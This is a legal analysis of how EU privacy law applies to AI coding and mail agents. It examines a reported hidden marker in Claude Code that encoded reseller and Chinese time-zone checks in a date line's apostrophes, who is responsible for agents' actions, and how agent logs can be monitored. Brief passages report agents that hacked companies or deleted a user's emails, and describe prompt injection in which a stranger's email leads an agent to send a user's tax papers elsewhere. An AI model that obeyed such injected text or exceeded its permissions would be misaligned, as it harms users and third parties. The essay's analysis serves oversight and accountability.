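The date line can use either of two separators and any of four apostrophes, so it has eight possible forms, enough to record the answers to three yes-or-no checks. "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30" has slashes and the character U+02B9, which means all three answers are yes: the host name was on the domain list, it contained a lab keyword, and the computer used a Chinese time zone. Schmalbach got this line by reproducing the function with the address deepseek.cn and the time zone Asia/Shanghai.

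The signal revealed little else. Schmalbach found that the function didn't look up the user's public IP address, inspect network connections or search for VPN programs. The date line recorded that a host name matched a list, but not the name itself. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* found no evidence that the marker uploaded files, stole passwords or let anyone run commands on the computer. The marker also didn't give each device a unique number. Antiy, which is very critical of Anthropic, rejects the label "spyware" in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* but still calls the marker a "backdoor risk".

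### Anthropic's account and the disputed dates

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed on X that the code was real. According to Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, Shihipar described it as an experiment, begun in March, to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs and can copy much of the original model's ability. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had "been meaning to take this down for a while".

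Anthropic had reasons to worry about both. In February it accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Alibaba denied. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggests that a US export order of 12 June may have prompted the marker, but the code had shipped more than two months before that order.

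Schmalbach compared consecutive versions and found the code in 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90. The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) dates version 2.1.91 to 2 April, while Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* puts it around 3 April. Neither date fits a March launch. Anthropic may have started the experiment internally before release, but it hasn't explained the discrepancy. Belanger and The Next Web both report Shihipar's statement, so Agentpedia is wrong to say that no source quotes Anthropic on a March experiment.

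Sources also differ on the removal date. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, expected the corrected version on 2 July, while 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, gives 1 July. The time difference between California and China might explain the discrepancy. According to Agentpedia, the release was version 2.1.197, from the early hours of 1 July, and its public changelog didn't mention the removal. The Next Web reports that the release notes for 2.1.91 hadn't mentioned the marker either.

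Anthropic has not disclosed whether its servers read the marks, how long it kept them, or whether it restricted any accounts because of them, and outsiders can't determine this from the client's code. Penligent also asks whether Claude Code's telemetry switch turned the marker off. The switch probably didn't, because the functions Thereallo published depend on the server address and never refer to the switch.

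### The time zone and server address under Article 5(3)

Claude Code needs the server address to know where to send a request, and the time zone helps it give the model the right date. The strictly necessary exemption should cover those uses. Using them to look for resellers was a separate purpose, which needed consent or its own exemption under the CNIL's reasoning about Microsoft's Bing cookie.

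Claude Code derived the marks from the two settings and put them in a request to an outside server. Because derived information left the device, this counts as access under the EDPB's reading and probably under the German authorities' narrower test. The request went to the custom server first. Schmalbach, who captured no live traffic, points out that the server's operator might not have passed the line on to Anthropic. On the EDPB's reading, that would not be a defense for Anthropic, because its program gave the instruction to send the line.

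The case is harder for a company in Berlin whose gateway matched neither list. Its client read the settings and made the comparisons, but then sent the same date line as a client using Anthropic's own server. Anthropic could argue that nothing derived from the settings had left the device. However, someone who knows that the client would have marked a match can learn from the absence of a mark. This was therefore probably access too, although a court might reasonably hesitate to say so.

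Anthropic's best argument for the "strictly necessary" exemption is that resale and mass copying threaten the service honest users requested. Resellers can also harm their own customers. Tom's Hardware reports on research into proxy networks that collect users' prompts and outputs and resell them as training data. A check that protected users from such networks would have a good claim to the exemption, but Claude Code never warned anyone that their server was on the list.

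Shihipar's explanation also weakens Anthropic's case, because it is hard to see how the marker could still have been strictly necessary if the team had stronger measures and had long meant to remove it. The marker was also easy to avoid, since a determined abuser could change the host name or time zone, or alter the program. Thereallo notes that the people it was most likely to classify were therefore "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things".

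Anthropic probably needed consent under the Working Party's 2012 test, which depends on whether the function the user requested would work without the access. Craddock's reading allows a provider to define its own service, so Anthropic could treat keeping resellers out as part of that service. The French decisions don't settle whether Anthropic needed consent, because the CNIL left most of Microsoft's security purposes undecided.

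If the exemption applied, Article 5(3) wouldn't have required Anthropic to tell users about the check, because the article's duty to inform is part of asking for consent. The GDPR has a separate duty to inform, which applies even when a company doesn't need consent.

### When three bits are personal data

Three bits can't identify anyone on their own, because thousands of people could use the same reseller in the same time zone and send the same date line. But the GDPR applies once the marks relate to a person whom Anthropic can identify, either alone or with help it could reasonably get from someone else.

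That link would often have been easy to make. A request normally belongs to an account, and the code that Thereallo published puts the date line in the same context as the user's email address, when the client knows it. Suppose a Chinese developer living in Paris keeps a laptop on Shanghai time and uses a gateway on the domain list. If Anthropic receives the marks with the developer's email address, it learns two things about an identifiable person, so the marks are personal data. The GDPR protects anyone in the EU to whom a company offers its service, regardless of nationality.

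Resold accounts are less clear. A reseller may open one account under a false name and share it among many customers. The marks would then describe a customer whom Anthropic might have no realistic way to identify, unless an email address or something in the prompt revealed the person's identity. A company's shared gateway raises a similar problem, because the host name describes the company's server while the time zone comes from one employee's computer.

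Anthropic could also have counted the marks for statistics and deleted them immediately. That would reduce the effect on users, but the GDPR would still apply while Anthropic held the marks linked to an account. A purely statistical use is less likely because Shihipar said the purpose was to prevent account abuse, which normally requires finding the accounts responsible.

### What the GDPR requires a maker to disclose

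Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR requires companies to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Anthropic might well meet the lawfulness requirement without consent, since recital 47 recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud. Unauthorised resale isn't always fraud, but a company can also have a legitimate interest in enforcing its terms.

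Articles 12 to 14 specify what companies must tell people, and when. Article 12 requires a notice that is concise, easy to find and in plain language. Under Article 13, a company that collects data from the person concerned must disclose, at the time of collection, its identity, the purposes and legal basis of the processing, who receives the data, how long it keeps them and what rights the person has. If it relies on a legitimate interest, it must also state that interest.

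Article 14 covers data that a company obtains from a source other than the person. It generally gives the company up to a month to inform the person, and requires it to name the categories of data. Article 13 doesn't require the company to name the categories, apparently because the legislators assumed that people know what data they are handing over, which isn't true when the signal is covert.

Article 13 still seems to apply. Article 29 Working Party guidelines, endorsed by the EDPB, treat data that a company captures by observing someone, for example through software, as collected from that person. Anthropic's own program produced the marks on the user's computer, which weakens the possible reply that Anthropic received them from the gateway's operator.

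Anthropic has a more promising defence in its privacy policy. The Next Web reports that the policy says the company collects this kind of data. If the policy also listed abuse prevention as a purpose and explained the legal basis and retention period, Anthropic may have provided most of the information listed in Article 13. The GDPR doesn't require a notice to describe every field in a request.

It also doesn't require companies to send data in a form people can read. Programs routinely compress or encrypt what they send, and Article 12's rules on form apply to the notice, not the data. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company has agreed to put machine-readable marks in content from new models, under a code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Readers may never notice these marks but can find out that they exist.

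The stronger complaint about the date line is that it was unfair. Claude Code has documented telemetry that users can turn off, and a user who found that setting could reasonably think it covered the client's routine reports on how they used the program. Anthropic also tells gateway operators about minor traffic, such as a probe that warms up the connection. An administrator who read all of this documentation would still not have known that choosing a custom server started a comparison with hidden lists.

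Not everyone was surprised or angry. Agentpedia reports that the top commenter in the most popular Reddit discussion dismissed the issue, saying that ordinary software collects far more data. That is a fair point about the amount of data, and a regulator would probably consider it when deciding how serious any breach was. It is a weaker answer to the charge of unfairness, because people can expect software to collect data without expecting it to hide the data in a date.

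### Secrecy as a defence

A company might say that telling people about an abuse check would defeat the check's purpose. Article 14 exempts a company from informing people directly if doing so would make the aims of the processing impossible to achieve or seriously impair them, but the company must still take measures to protect those people, such as publishing the information.

Article 13 has no equivalent exception and exempts only information that the person already has. Article 23 lets the EU or a member state restrict these duties by law, for example to prevent crime or protect other people's rights, but a company can't create a restriction for itself. A maker that collects data from a user's device therefore can't withhold the required information just because secrecy would be useful.

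The maker can still keep many details private. It could write: "If you use a custom server, Claude Code checks whether the server belongs to a known reseller and includes the result in its requests." This would disclose the check and its purpose without revealing the 147 domains or what each apostrophe means. The maker might have to explain more if the result automatically led to a decision with serious consequences for the user, because Article 13 then requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Even then, it wouldn't necessarily have to publish the whole list of domains.

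Critics of the marker proposed similar solutions. Thereallo suggested a documented telemetry field, a public policy or an entry in the release notes. Schmalbach thought Anthropic could document the category of detection, or say that prompts might include information about routing. Penligent accepted that a provider could keep its detection rules private on its own servers, but objected to a program on the user's computer that hides the result in ordinary text.

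Even a short notice would have weakened the marker, because a reseller who learned that Anthropic checked host names could evade it by registering a new host name in minutes. Secrecy therefore mattered more for this marker than for many other checks. But the marker was also poorly hidden from resellers. Schmalbach points out that a reseller's server receives the full prompt, including the marks, so an operator who examined the raw characters could have found them and restored the ordinary line. The reseller's customers were much less likely to look.

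Anthropic's other defences against distillation weaken the claim that secrecy was necessary. According to Penligent, Anthropic has publicly described using classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting to detect distillation in the requests its servers receive, including coordinated activity across many accounts. Abusers can learn from that description that the checks exist, but not the exact patterns or thresholds. A distiller who knows about the checks still has to make many requests, which are hard to disguise.

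The comparison has limits, because server-side analysis may miss a small reseller whose customers behave like ordinary developers. To show that a hidden client check was worth having, Anthropic would need evidence that the check caught abuse the server missed, and it has published none. Without it, the marker looks like a convenient experiment that Anthropic could have disclosed in general terms or done without.

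### Official responses

China seems to have taken the only official action on the marker so far. On 8 July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, a platform run by China's industry ministry, issued a warning about Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. Reuters' *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) says the platform advised people to uninstall those versions or upgrade. The start of the range matches Schmalbach's findings and the end matches Agentpedia's date for the marker's removal, although researchers have published checks of only a few versions in between.

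According to the warning, Claude Code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without consent. If that claim refers only to the marks, it goes further than the published code supports. A time zone gives only a rough location, and the marks contained no identifier, though the same request could include an email address. The warning was security advice, not a finding that Anthropic had broken a data protection law.

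Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). That may answer a complaint about losing access, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't tell its authorised customers about the check. Companies in Europe that used Anthropic's documented gateway setting were allowed to use the product, and the client checked their settings too.

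No European data protection authority appears to have announced an investigation of the marker. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but that investigation concerns agents that hacked other companies. It therefore remains undecided whether the date line broke European law.

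## Who answers for what an agent does on its own

Anthropic's engineers wrote the code that changed the date line, so nobody disputes that the change was Anthropic's act. Responsibility is harder to assign when a model chooses, halfway through a task, to open a file or change a setting, because the user set the goal, the model chose the step, and the maker's client software carried it out.

The agent itself can't be responsible. According to *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report by the UK's data protection authority (ICO), agents aren't legal entities, and the organisations that use them remain responsible for what happens to personal data, even if they try to blame the agents for errors. Responsibility can therefore fall on the user, the user's employer, the agent's maker and any other company whose software or service the agent brings in.

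### A request to sort out tax papers

Suppose a woman types "sort out my tax papers" into an agent on her laptop. The model runs on its maker's servers. The agent reads her mailbox to find receipts, installs a small program that converts scanned documents, and saves a summary in a folder. She mentioned none of these steps. The table gives probable answers under Article 5(3), which no court has yet applied to a case like this.

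| Step | Did she request it? | What leaves the laptop? | Who is probably responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the mailbox | Yes, for messages about tax | The messages that the model reads | The agent's maker, with an exemption for messages the task needs |
| Installing a converter | Only by implication | A download request, and whatever the converter later sends | Disputed for the installation; the converter's maker for what its program then stores or sends |
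| Saving a summary | Yes | Nothing more, if the file stays in the folder | The user |

The first row assumes that a mail program keeps the messages on her laptop. If the maker's servers collect them directly from her email provider, nobody reads anything on her device, and only the GDPR applies. If the agent opens her webmail in a browser, the laptop holds each message in working memory. The EDPB counts that as storage, so Article 5(3) applies again once the client sends the text to the model.

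One way to decide who gains access to the messages is to treat the agent as the user's tool. A person who copies a file with a typed command has copied it herself, so perhaps a person who asks an agent to copy it has too. The EDPB leaves a user's own act of storing information outside Article 5(3), although the rule still covers anyone else's access to that information.

The other approach is to trace the instruction, since the EDPB looks for whoever instructs the device to send information. Here, the instruction to open a particular message comes from a computer that the maker runs, and the message then goes back to that computer. This is closer to the EDPB's idea of access than most installed software is, even though no employee of the maker chose the message.

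For reading, I would expect a court to prefer the second view.

The tool theory fits the saved summary better, because the file stays with the user and serves nobody else. The choice of theory often makes no difference, because a step the task needs either counts as the user's own or falls under the maker's strictly necessary exemption. It matters when the agent does more than the task needs, for instance by opening letters from the user's doctor that have nothing to do with tax. If every step counted as the user's own, the maker would not be responsible for steps she never wanted.

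Installing the converter wasn't strictly necessary if the laptop already had a program that could do the job. The installer might also ask permission to collect usage data, and the agent might click "accept". *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, and advises against letting it consent automatically without some control.

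Under Planet49, consent requires active behaviour that shows the person's own wishes. A click that she neither saw nor asked for hardly shows her wishes, though it might if she had told the agent to accept such requests. The converter's maker may not know that software clicked, but it would probably still bear the risk, because the GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to prove it.

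### Employers, makers and private users

The GDPR distinguishes a controller from a processor, which handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The AEPD suggests working out the roles by asking what relationship the organisations would have if a person did the same job without an agent. An outside service that receives personal data to carry out part of the task is normally a processor. A car rental agency that sends an employer an employee's billing information is a controller, and remains one when an agent makes the request.

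If a bookkeeper gives the same instruction about her employer's tax papers, the employer is the controller, even though she typed the request. Bristows' *Data Protection Top 10* (2025) describes a UK case in which a company director had made and shared recordings of a person. The court held that the company was the controller, rather than the director personally, because he had acted as a director. An employee who used the mailbox for her own purposes would be in a weaker position to argue that she was not the controller.

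Employers can't avoid responsibility for an agent's actions by leaving staff to supervise it. The AEPD says that users and supervisors need clearly assigned responsibilities, but that these can't replace the controller's diligence in designing the work and selecting the agent. It also warns about "BYOAgentic", where employees build their own agents outside the organisation's policies.

The agent's maker is usually the employer's processor while it only follows the employer's instructions. If the maker decides to use the bookkeeper's files to train a model, it becomes a controller for that use. The AEPD lists retraining and security among the purposes that suppliers may add, and accepts that some of these may be lawful. If the employer and the maker decide on a use together, they are joint controllers. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, joint controllers needn't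 have equal responsibility, but they must set out who does what.

A maker may also have no role. If the agent and its model run entirely on the employer's machines and send nothing back to the maker, the AEPD sees no further responsibilities to divide. The GDPR puts its duties on those who process personal data, and selling a program doesn't by itself mean processing the buyer's files.

The GDPR doesn't apply to the woman with her own tax papers, because it exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity". She needs no legal basis for reading her own mail, even though it contains other people's data. The AEPD's guide doesn't cover domestic use, but notes that it may still have legal implications.

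Recital 18 of the GDPR confines the household exemption to activities with no connection to professional or commercial work, so a freelancer whose tax papers include clients' invoices may well be a controller. The Court of Justice has also interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2014 it refused to apply it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath outside.

Recital 18 adds that the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors who provide the means for household activities, so the maker can't share the woman's exemption. It could call itself her processor for the work she requested, but it also decides how long prompts stay on its servers, which abuse checks it runs and whether it trains on her conversations, and it is a controller for those decisions.

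The ICO says suppliers should make sure that their systems suit their customers and the tasks, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent without help. This matters most for agents with wide permissions. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 against OpenClaw and similar agents because users give them full access to their computers, including email, files and online services. The authority feared data breaches and account takeovers.

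### Memory and access rights

After finishing the tax summary, the agent may retain what it learned. CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's AI and Digital Council, distinguishes the context of a task, which the system deletes when the task ends, from memory, which it keeps for later tasks. Each agent in a larger system may have its own memory, and several agents may also share one.

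The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reports that the council published the note with the CNIL on 20 July 2026 and that the note isn't binding. Similarly, the ICO expressly said that the British report wasn't guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

In one of CIANum's examples, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder that an agent can read. The user can't easily check whether the agent's memory still holds the contents, and the agent may use them again. Someone who wants to correct or erase information may not know which agent collected it, where it went or which company to ask.

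Both authorities propose dividing up an agent's memory. The AEPD recommends separating it by purpose, and where appropriate by case and user, with strict retention periods and the option of turning storage off. CIANum suggests giving each agent a separate memory whose entries expire automatically. The agent could then remember where the woman keeps her receipts without remembering that one of them was for psychotherapy.

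The AEPD also says that agents must not reduce people's GDPR rights, so controllers have to design an agent's memory in a way that lets them find, correct and erase personal data. Even the prompts employees type could fall within a justified access request. If the bookkeeper asks the agent whether a named supplier has cheated on an invoice, the supplier's owner may have a right to see that prompt.

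People can also ask who has received their data. Bristows reports that in the recordings case, the court held that the company should in principle name the recipients, but let it withhold the names under an exemption that protects other people's data. An employer would find it harder to justify withholding the name of a software company that received an email from its agent. To answer, the employer would need to know which services the agent had used.

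### People who write to someone with an agent

The woman's mailbox also contains messages from her accountant, her landlord and her sister. Article 5(3) does not require their consent, because they are neither subscribers nor users of her laptop. They have no GDPR claim against her, because the household exemption covers her. They can use their GDPR rights only against the maker, and only if they find out that it has their messages.

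The user's permission isn't consent from the other people whose data is involved, so the maker needs another legal basis for handling that data, most likely legitimate interests. In guidelines on collecting web data for AI training, the EDPB (2026) repeats that this basis has three conditions, all of which must be met: the interest must be legitimate, processing the data must be necessary for it, and the other person's interests must not override it.

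Finding a receipt in the accountant's email could meet those conditions. People who send email expect the recipient to search and sort it with software, although they may not expect a copy to go to an AI company. The maker would have a much weaker case for keeping the message after the task. It should also avoid reading more than it needs. In the AEPD's example, an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or just ask the organiser about that one person. A mailbox agent can likewise search for receipts instead of reading every message.

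The ICO calls handling people's data without their knowledge "invisible processing". Article 14 of the GDPR generally requires a company to inform those people, but the company can publish the information instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. A maker could probably rely on this exception for the accountant, who will almost certainly never read the published notice.

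Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) said on 4 December 2026 that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to private data, and that third parties who write to the agent's user are likely to know nothing about this access. Several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents or similar tools extracted from private messages, but they committed not to after talks with the DPC.

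Besides recording a promise, the DPC called such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and said that the practice doesn't comply with the GDPR. It allows companies to train on special category data, such as health information, only in full compliance with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to use such data, and talks with the companies are continuing.

The statement is good for the accountant, but limited. It concerns training, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may read her message to complete the user's task, or how long the maker may keep it. Because it doesn't name any company or reproduce the commitments, outsiders can't tell whether the commitments cover a message the user has saved as a PDF, or a summary the agent wrote from several messages.

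The statement is also not a formal decision that a company could challenge in court. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision work as voluntary engagement, separate from formal inquiries, and the commitments seem to have come from such engagement. The DPC says it will take further action where necessary and keep assessing other issues with agents. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the DPC had expected more cases involving agents since at least September.

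### Hostile text and security duties

Some of an agent's actions come from instructions that neither the user nor the maker gave. An email, web page or document can contain text that the model treats as a command, which is called prompt injection. The AEPD notes that this can happen when an agent reads an incoming message, without the user clicking on anything. In the tax example, a stranger's email might lead the agent to send the woman's papers to somebody else.

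The stranger has no consent and no exemption, but will often be impossible to find, so attention turns to the companies that could have prevented the attack. Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate.

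A company that deploys a mail-reading agent can hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, some attacks succeeded even with mitigations in place. The AEPD describes a minimum safeguard called the "rule of 2", under which an agent needs human supervision if it can process unchecked input, reach sensitive information and act automatically. The tax agent does all three if it reads incoming mail, handles financial records and installs software without asking.

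The AEPD presents the rule only as a starting point, and it isn't law, but an employer that ignored it would have to explain why its own measures were adequate. Written instructions to the model probably wouldn't be enough. Schjødt's *Privacy Corner* (2025) reports that Sweden's authority reprimanded a hospital board under Article 32 for sending patient data in unencrypted emails. The hospital had an encryption tool and required staff to use it, but they didn't always do so. An instruction never to send tax papers outside the company has the same weakness if nothing in the software enforces it.

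The household exemption frees the private user from Article 32 of the GDPR, but her agent's maker must still protect the data it handles. If an agent destroys her files, she may have remedies beyond the GDPR. CIANum points to ordinary French liability law and the EU's new rules on defective products. Those rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and allow compensation for destroyed data that the owner didn't use professionally.

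### How far a broad permission goes

A maker might reply that the woman turned on automatic approval and told the agent to do whatever was necessary. This is useful evidence of what she requested, and it supports reading her receipts, and perhaps installing a converter, under the strictly necessary exemption. It is weaker evidence of consent, because she couldn't know which companies would receive her papers.

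It would be unreasonable to make her approve every message. The AEPD proposes letting people set consent by category of data, type of use and recipient, list what they allow and forbid, and change these settings during a task. She could let the agent read financial messages and send them to the model, but require it to ask her before sending anything to a new company. The ICO adds that explicit consent for sensitive data will be difficult unless people have a genuine choice, such as using the service without that data.

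Even a well-defined permission can't waive the accountant's rights, and it doesn't cover a stranger's commands just because the agent was technically able to follow them. Going beyond a permission may also break laws against unauthorised computer access, but that is a separate question.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts an agent's decisions about people when they rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The restriction would apply to an employer's agent that dismissed a worker over suspicious expenses, but not to one that only sorted receipts.

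Having a manager click "approve" may not avoid Article 22. CIANum cites the Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA judgment for the principle that human involvement must be real and influence the outcome. The judgment itself held that producing a credit score can already be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent's recommendation could be one too, if managers almost always follow it.

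### What a court would need to know

CIANum observes that when an agent sends an email to the wrong person or discloses confidential data, it is hard to find where the error began. It mentions a Meta employee whose OpenClaw agent deleted many of her work emails and was hard to stop remotely. Before assigning responsibility in such a case, a court would need to know exactly what the user requested, which permissions were in force and any warnings the user saw.

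The court would then need to trace the instruction that caused the action. If it came from fixed code, that suggests that the maker is responsible. If the model chose the action, the court would need to compare that choice with the user's request. If the instruction came from a stranger's email, the case becomes one about security. The court would also have to establish where the data were at the start, which companies received them, and whether any of those companies kept them for its own purposes. Contracts would help identify the controller, but a company that calls itself a processor can still be a controller if it makes the decisions.

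Finally, the court would ask who could reasonably have prevented the action. The maker might have known about a weakness that it could have fixed for all users, or an employer might have given the agent access to a whole mailbox when one folder was enough.

Much of this evidence exists only if someone recorded it, so the AEPD and CIANum both want agents' actions to be traceable. If the records don't show whether an instruction came from the user or from an email she received, that will usually count against the controller, because the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they complied. A private user covered by the household exemption has no such duty.

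## Can agents be logged and monitored lawfully

Suppose a bookkeeper's agent sends a customer the wrong invoice. To find out why, her employer needs a log of what she typed, which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what they returned. That log will also contain the customer's address, perhaps a password, and anything else that was in the files. It is therefore a second copy, all in one place, of the private material that Article 5(3) and the GDPR protect.

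Like Jenkins and colleagues, the AEPD worries that such records can turn into surveillance, or "hyper-surveillance" when they contain more about users than privacy and security require. The people who manage the logs may also breach confidentiality or reuse the logs for other purposes, such as adjusting a model.

For traceability, the guide recommends recording the information used in each reasoning step, the sources and services consulted, and their inputs and outputs. It also recommends recording the model's randomness settings to make decisions repeatable. This level of detail is in tension with its advice to limit log files to essential information, with pseudonyms and expiry dates.

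A model that serves several departments receives prompts from all of them, so its log could gather information about everyone in one place. The AEPD recommends that a shared component like this record only the origin and type of each request. Each department can then keep the content in its own log, under its own rules.

### A log kept on the device for its user

Writing Claude Code's plaintext session log, for example, counts as storage, so Anthropic needs consent or an exemption. The log lets users resume earlier sessions, and anyone who does so has requested a feature that can't work without it. Necessity is harder to show for people who never resume a session. A maker could avoid having to show necessity by asking users at first launch whether to keep a log.

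Reading the log on the laptop doesn't count as access under the EDPB's guidelines as long as nothing derived from the log leaves the laptop. When the user resumes a session, the client sends the earlier conversation back to the model, but it does so at the user's request.

The GDPR requires little of a private user who keeps an agent's logs on their own device, because the household exemption applies, or of a software maker that never receives the logs. On a work laptop, the employer is normally the controller of the logs, even if no manager ever opens them. If a customer requests a copy of their data, the employer could have to search its employees' laptops, which is a good reason to keep local logs for only a short time.

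Security is the weak point of a log kept as a plaintext file in the home folder, because other programs running under the user's account, including other agents, can usually read it. If the agent opened a password file, the password may stay in the log until the log expires.

### A log sent to the maker for safety monitoring

A maker can do much of its safety monitoring with the prompts, commands and results that its servers already receive. It could also program the client to report what the servers don't receive, such as the other programs a command started. That extra reporting is access, and it has to pass the strict necessity test separately.

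Article 5(3) can also apply to monitoring on the server. The text reached the server because the user's task needed it, and on the CNIL's reasoning about Bing, monitoring would need its own exemption. As with checks on the device, the maker has a better claim to an exemption when the monitoring protects the user. The EU Council's negotiating position of October 2026 would add an exemption for the technical security of the service or device, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus*.

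Under the GDPR, a maker that monitors for its own purposes is a controller. The AEPD accepts legitimate interests as the basis for cybersecurity processing that is necessary, proportionate and confined to that purpose. A classifier that examines each session and keeps only the suspicious ones fits this description much better than an archive of every session. Users can object, and the maker must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

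The legal case for broad safety monitoring is probably weakest for sensitive data. The GDPR prohibits processing health data and similar categories unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests aren't on the list. If an agent sorts someone's medical letters, health data ends up in the safety log, and the agent's maker needs explicit consent or another exception, often one based on a specific law. A filter meant to keep health data out of the log will miss some letters.

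A user can request a copy of the personal data in the maker's log. The maker may withhold some material, possibly including its detection rules, to protect trade secrets or other people, but it can't refuse the whole request for that reason.

### A log sent to an employer

In August 2026, Anthropic extended its Compliance API, which business customers use to retrieve records, to Claude Code sessions on employees' machines. Anthropic's announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, describes the extension as a beta for Claude Enterprise customers. Each record contains the prompts, responses and tool activity, with the employee's verified ID and email address.

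According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the company records each conversation on its own servers as requests arrive. It installs nothing on the device to do this and collects only what the client was already sending. The question under Article 5(3) is therefore much the same as for the maker's own server-side monitoring.

The main alternative is OpenTelemetry, a standard format for exporting telemetry, which the client uses to stream events to a server the employer runs. The events can include the terminal type and folder paths, so the employer gets more information from the device, but it also holds the data itself and decides when to delete them.

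Anthropic keeps the transcripts for six years by default. Its documentation warns that nothing masks passwords or personal data in them. Keeping every session that long would be hard to justify under the GDPR, which lets a company hold personal data only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. A much shorter period is feasible, since Anthropic keeps transcripts for 30 days for organisations that use its settings for US health privacy law.

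An employer can set its own retention period, but Anthropic says it stores each message for the period in force when it captured the message. If an employer switches from six years to 90 days, the API immediately stops returning messages older than 90 days, but Anthropic apparently still stores them for the original six years. A careful employer would therefore choose the period before turning on the API.

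Employees can rarely consent freely, so most employers will rely on legitimate interests or a legal duty, together with any national employment rules. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights set out limits on such monitoring in the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, whom a Romanian company had dismissed after recording his personal messages on a work account. The court found that his right to private life had been violated because the Romanian courts hadn't properly checked, among other things, whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A general policy that "we may monitor systems" would be a poor way to warn employees that managers can read every prompt.

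German employers must also negotiate with their works council, the body that represents a company's employees, over technical systems that can monitor behaviour or performance. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT, partly because the staff used private accounts whose records the employer couldn't see. An employer that turns on the Compliance API can see the records, so it would struggle to make the same argument.

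An employer's purpose for keeping transcripts can also change after it collects them. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists Above Security, which brings Claude Code sessions into an AI-powered "insider risk" platform. An employer that told staff it kept transcripts for audits would need to tell them about this use and justify it separately. Such a tool might be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

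Access requests can come from the employee or from people whose data the agent opened. A customer of a Finnish bank, who had also worked there, asked which staff had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those consultations, but not normally to the names of employees acting on the bank's instructions. A customer could probably likewise learn when and why a bookkeeper's agent opened their file. Erasure requests are harder to meet because the Compliance API cannot delete individual sessions.

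The transcript shows what the model requested and the text that came back, but not everything that happened on the laptop. If the agent runs a script that deletes twenty files without listing them, the transcript may show only the command and the word "done". The transcript also omits the model's reasoning, the system prompt and images. The API excludes Claude Code sessions that authenticate with a developer's API key or run through another company's cloud platform.

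The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), written from the viewpoint of the security company Token Security, adds to the list local configurations, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) and the activity of other companies' models. Token Security has an interest in finding gaps, but Anthropic's documentation supports the basic point. The article also reports a survey Token Security commissioned of 418 IT and security professionals. In it, 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year.

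An employer could fill these gaps with software that monitors files and processes on each laptop. The software would produce better evidence, but it would read much more from the device and need a stronger justification.

### A log handed to an outside auditor

If a maker gives an auditor a sample of logs from its servers, nobody reads anything new on a user's device. If the auditor's program collects the logs from laptops, Article 5(3) applies to that collection, and the user's earlier request for help with invoices hardly covers it. A user's choice to send the auditor their own log can count as consent if they know what the log contains.

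An auditor who decides which questions to investigate, or keeps the logs for later studies, is more likely to be a controller than a processor. Either way, the client should ask whether the auditor needs the real text. A list of actions and approvals is enough to check whether an agent followed its permission settings, but the auditor needs the email itself to check whether a hostile email misled the agent. The auditor could read such messages on the client's system, under supervision, and take away only the findings.

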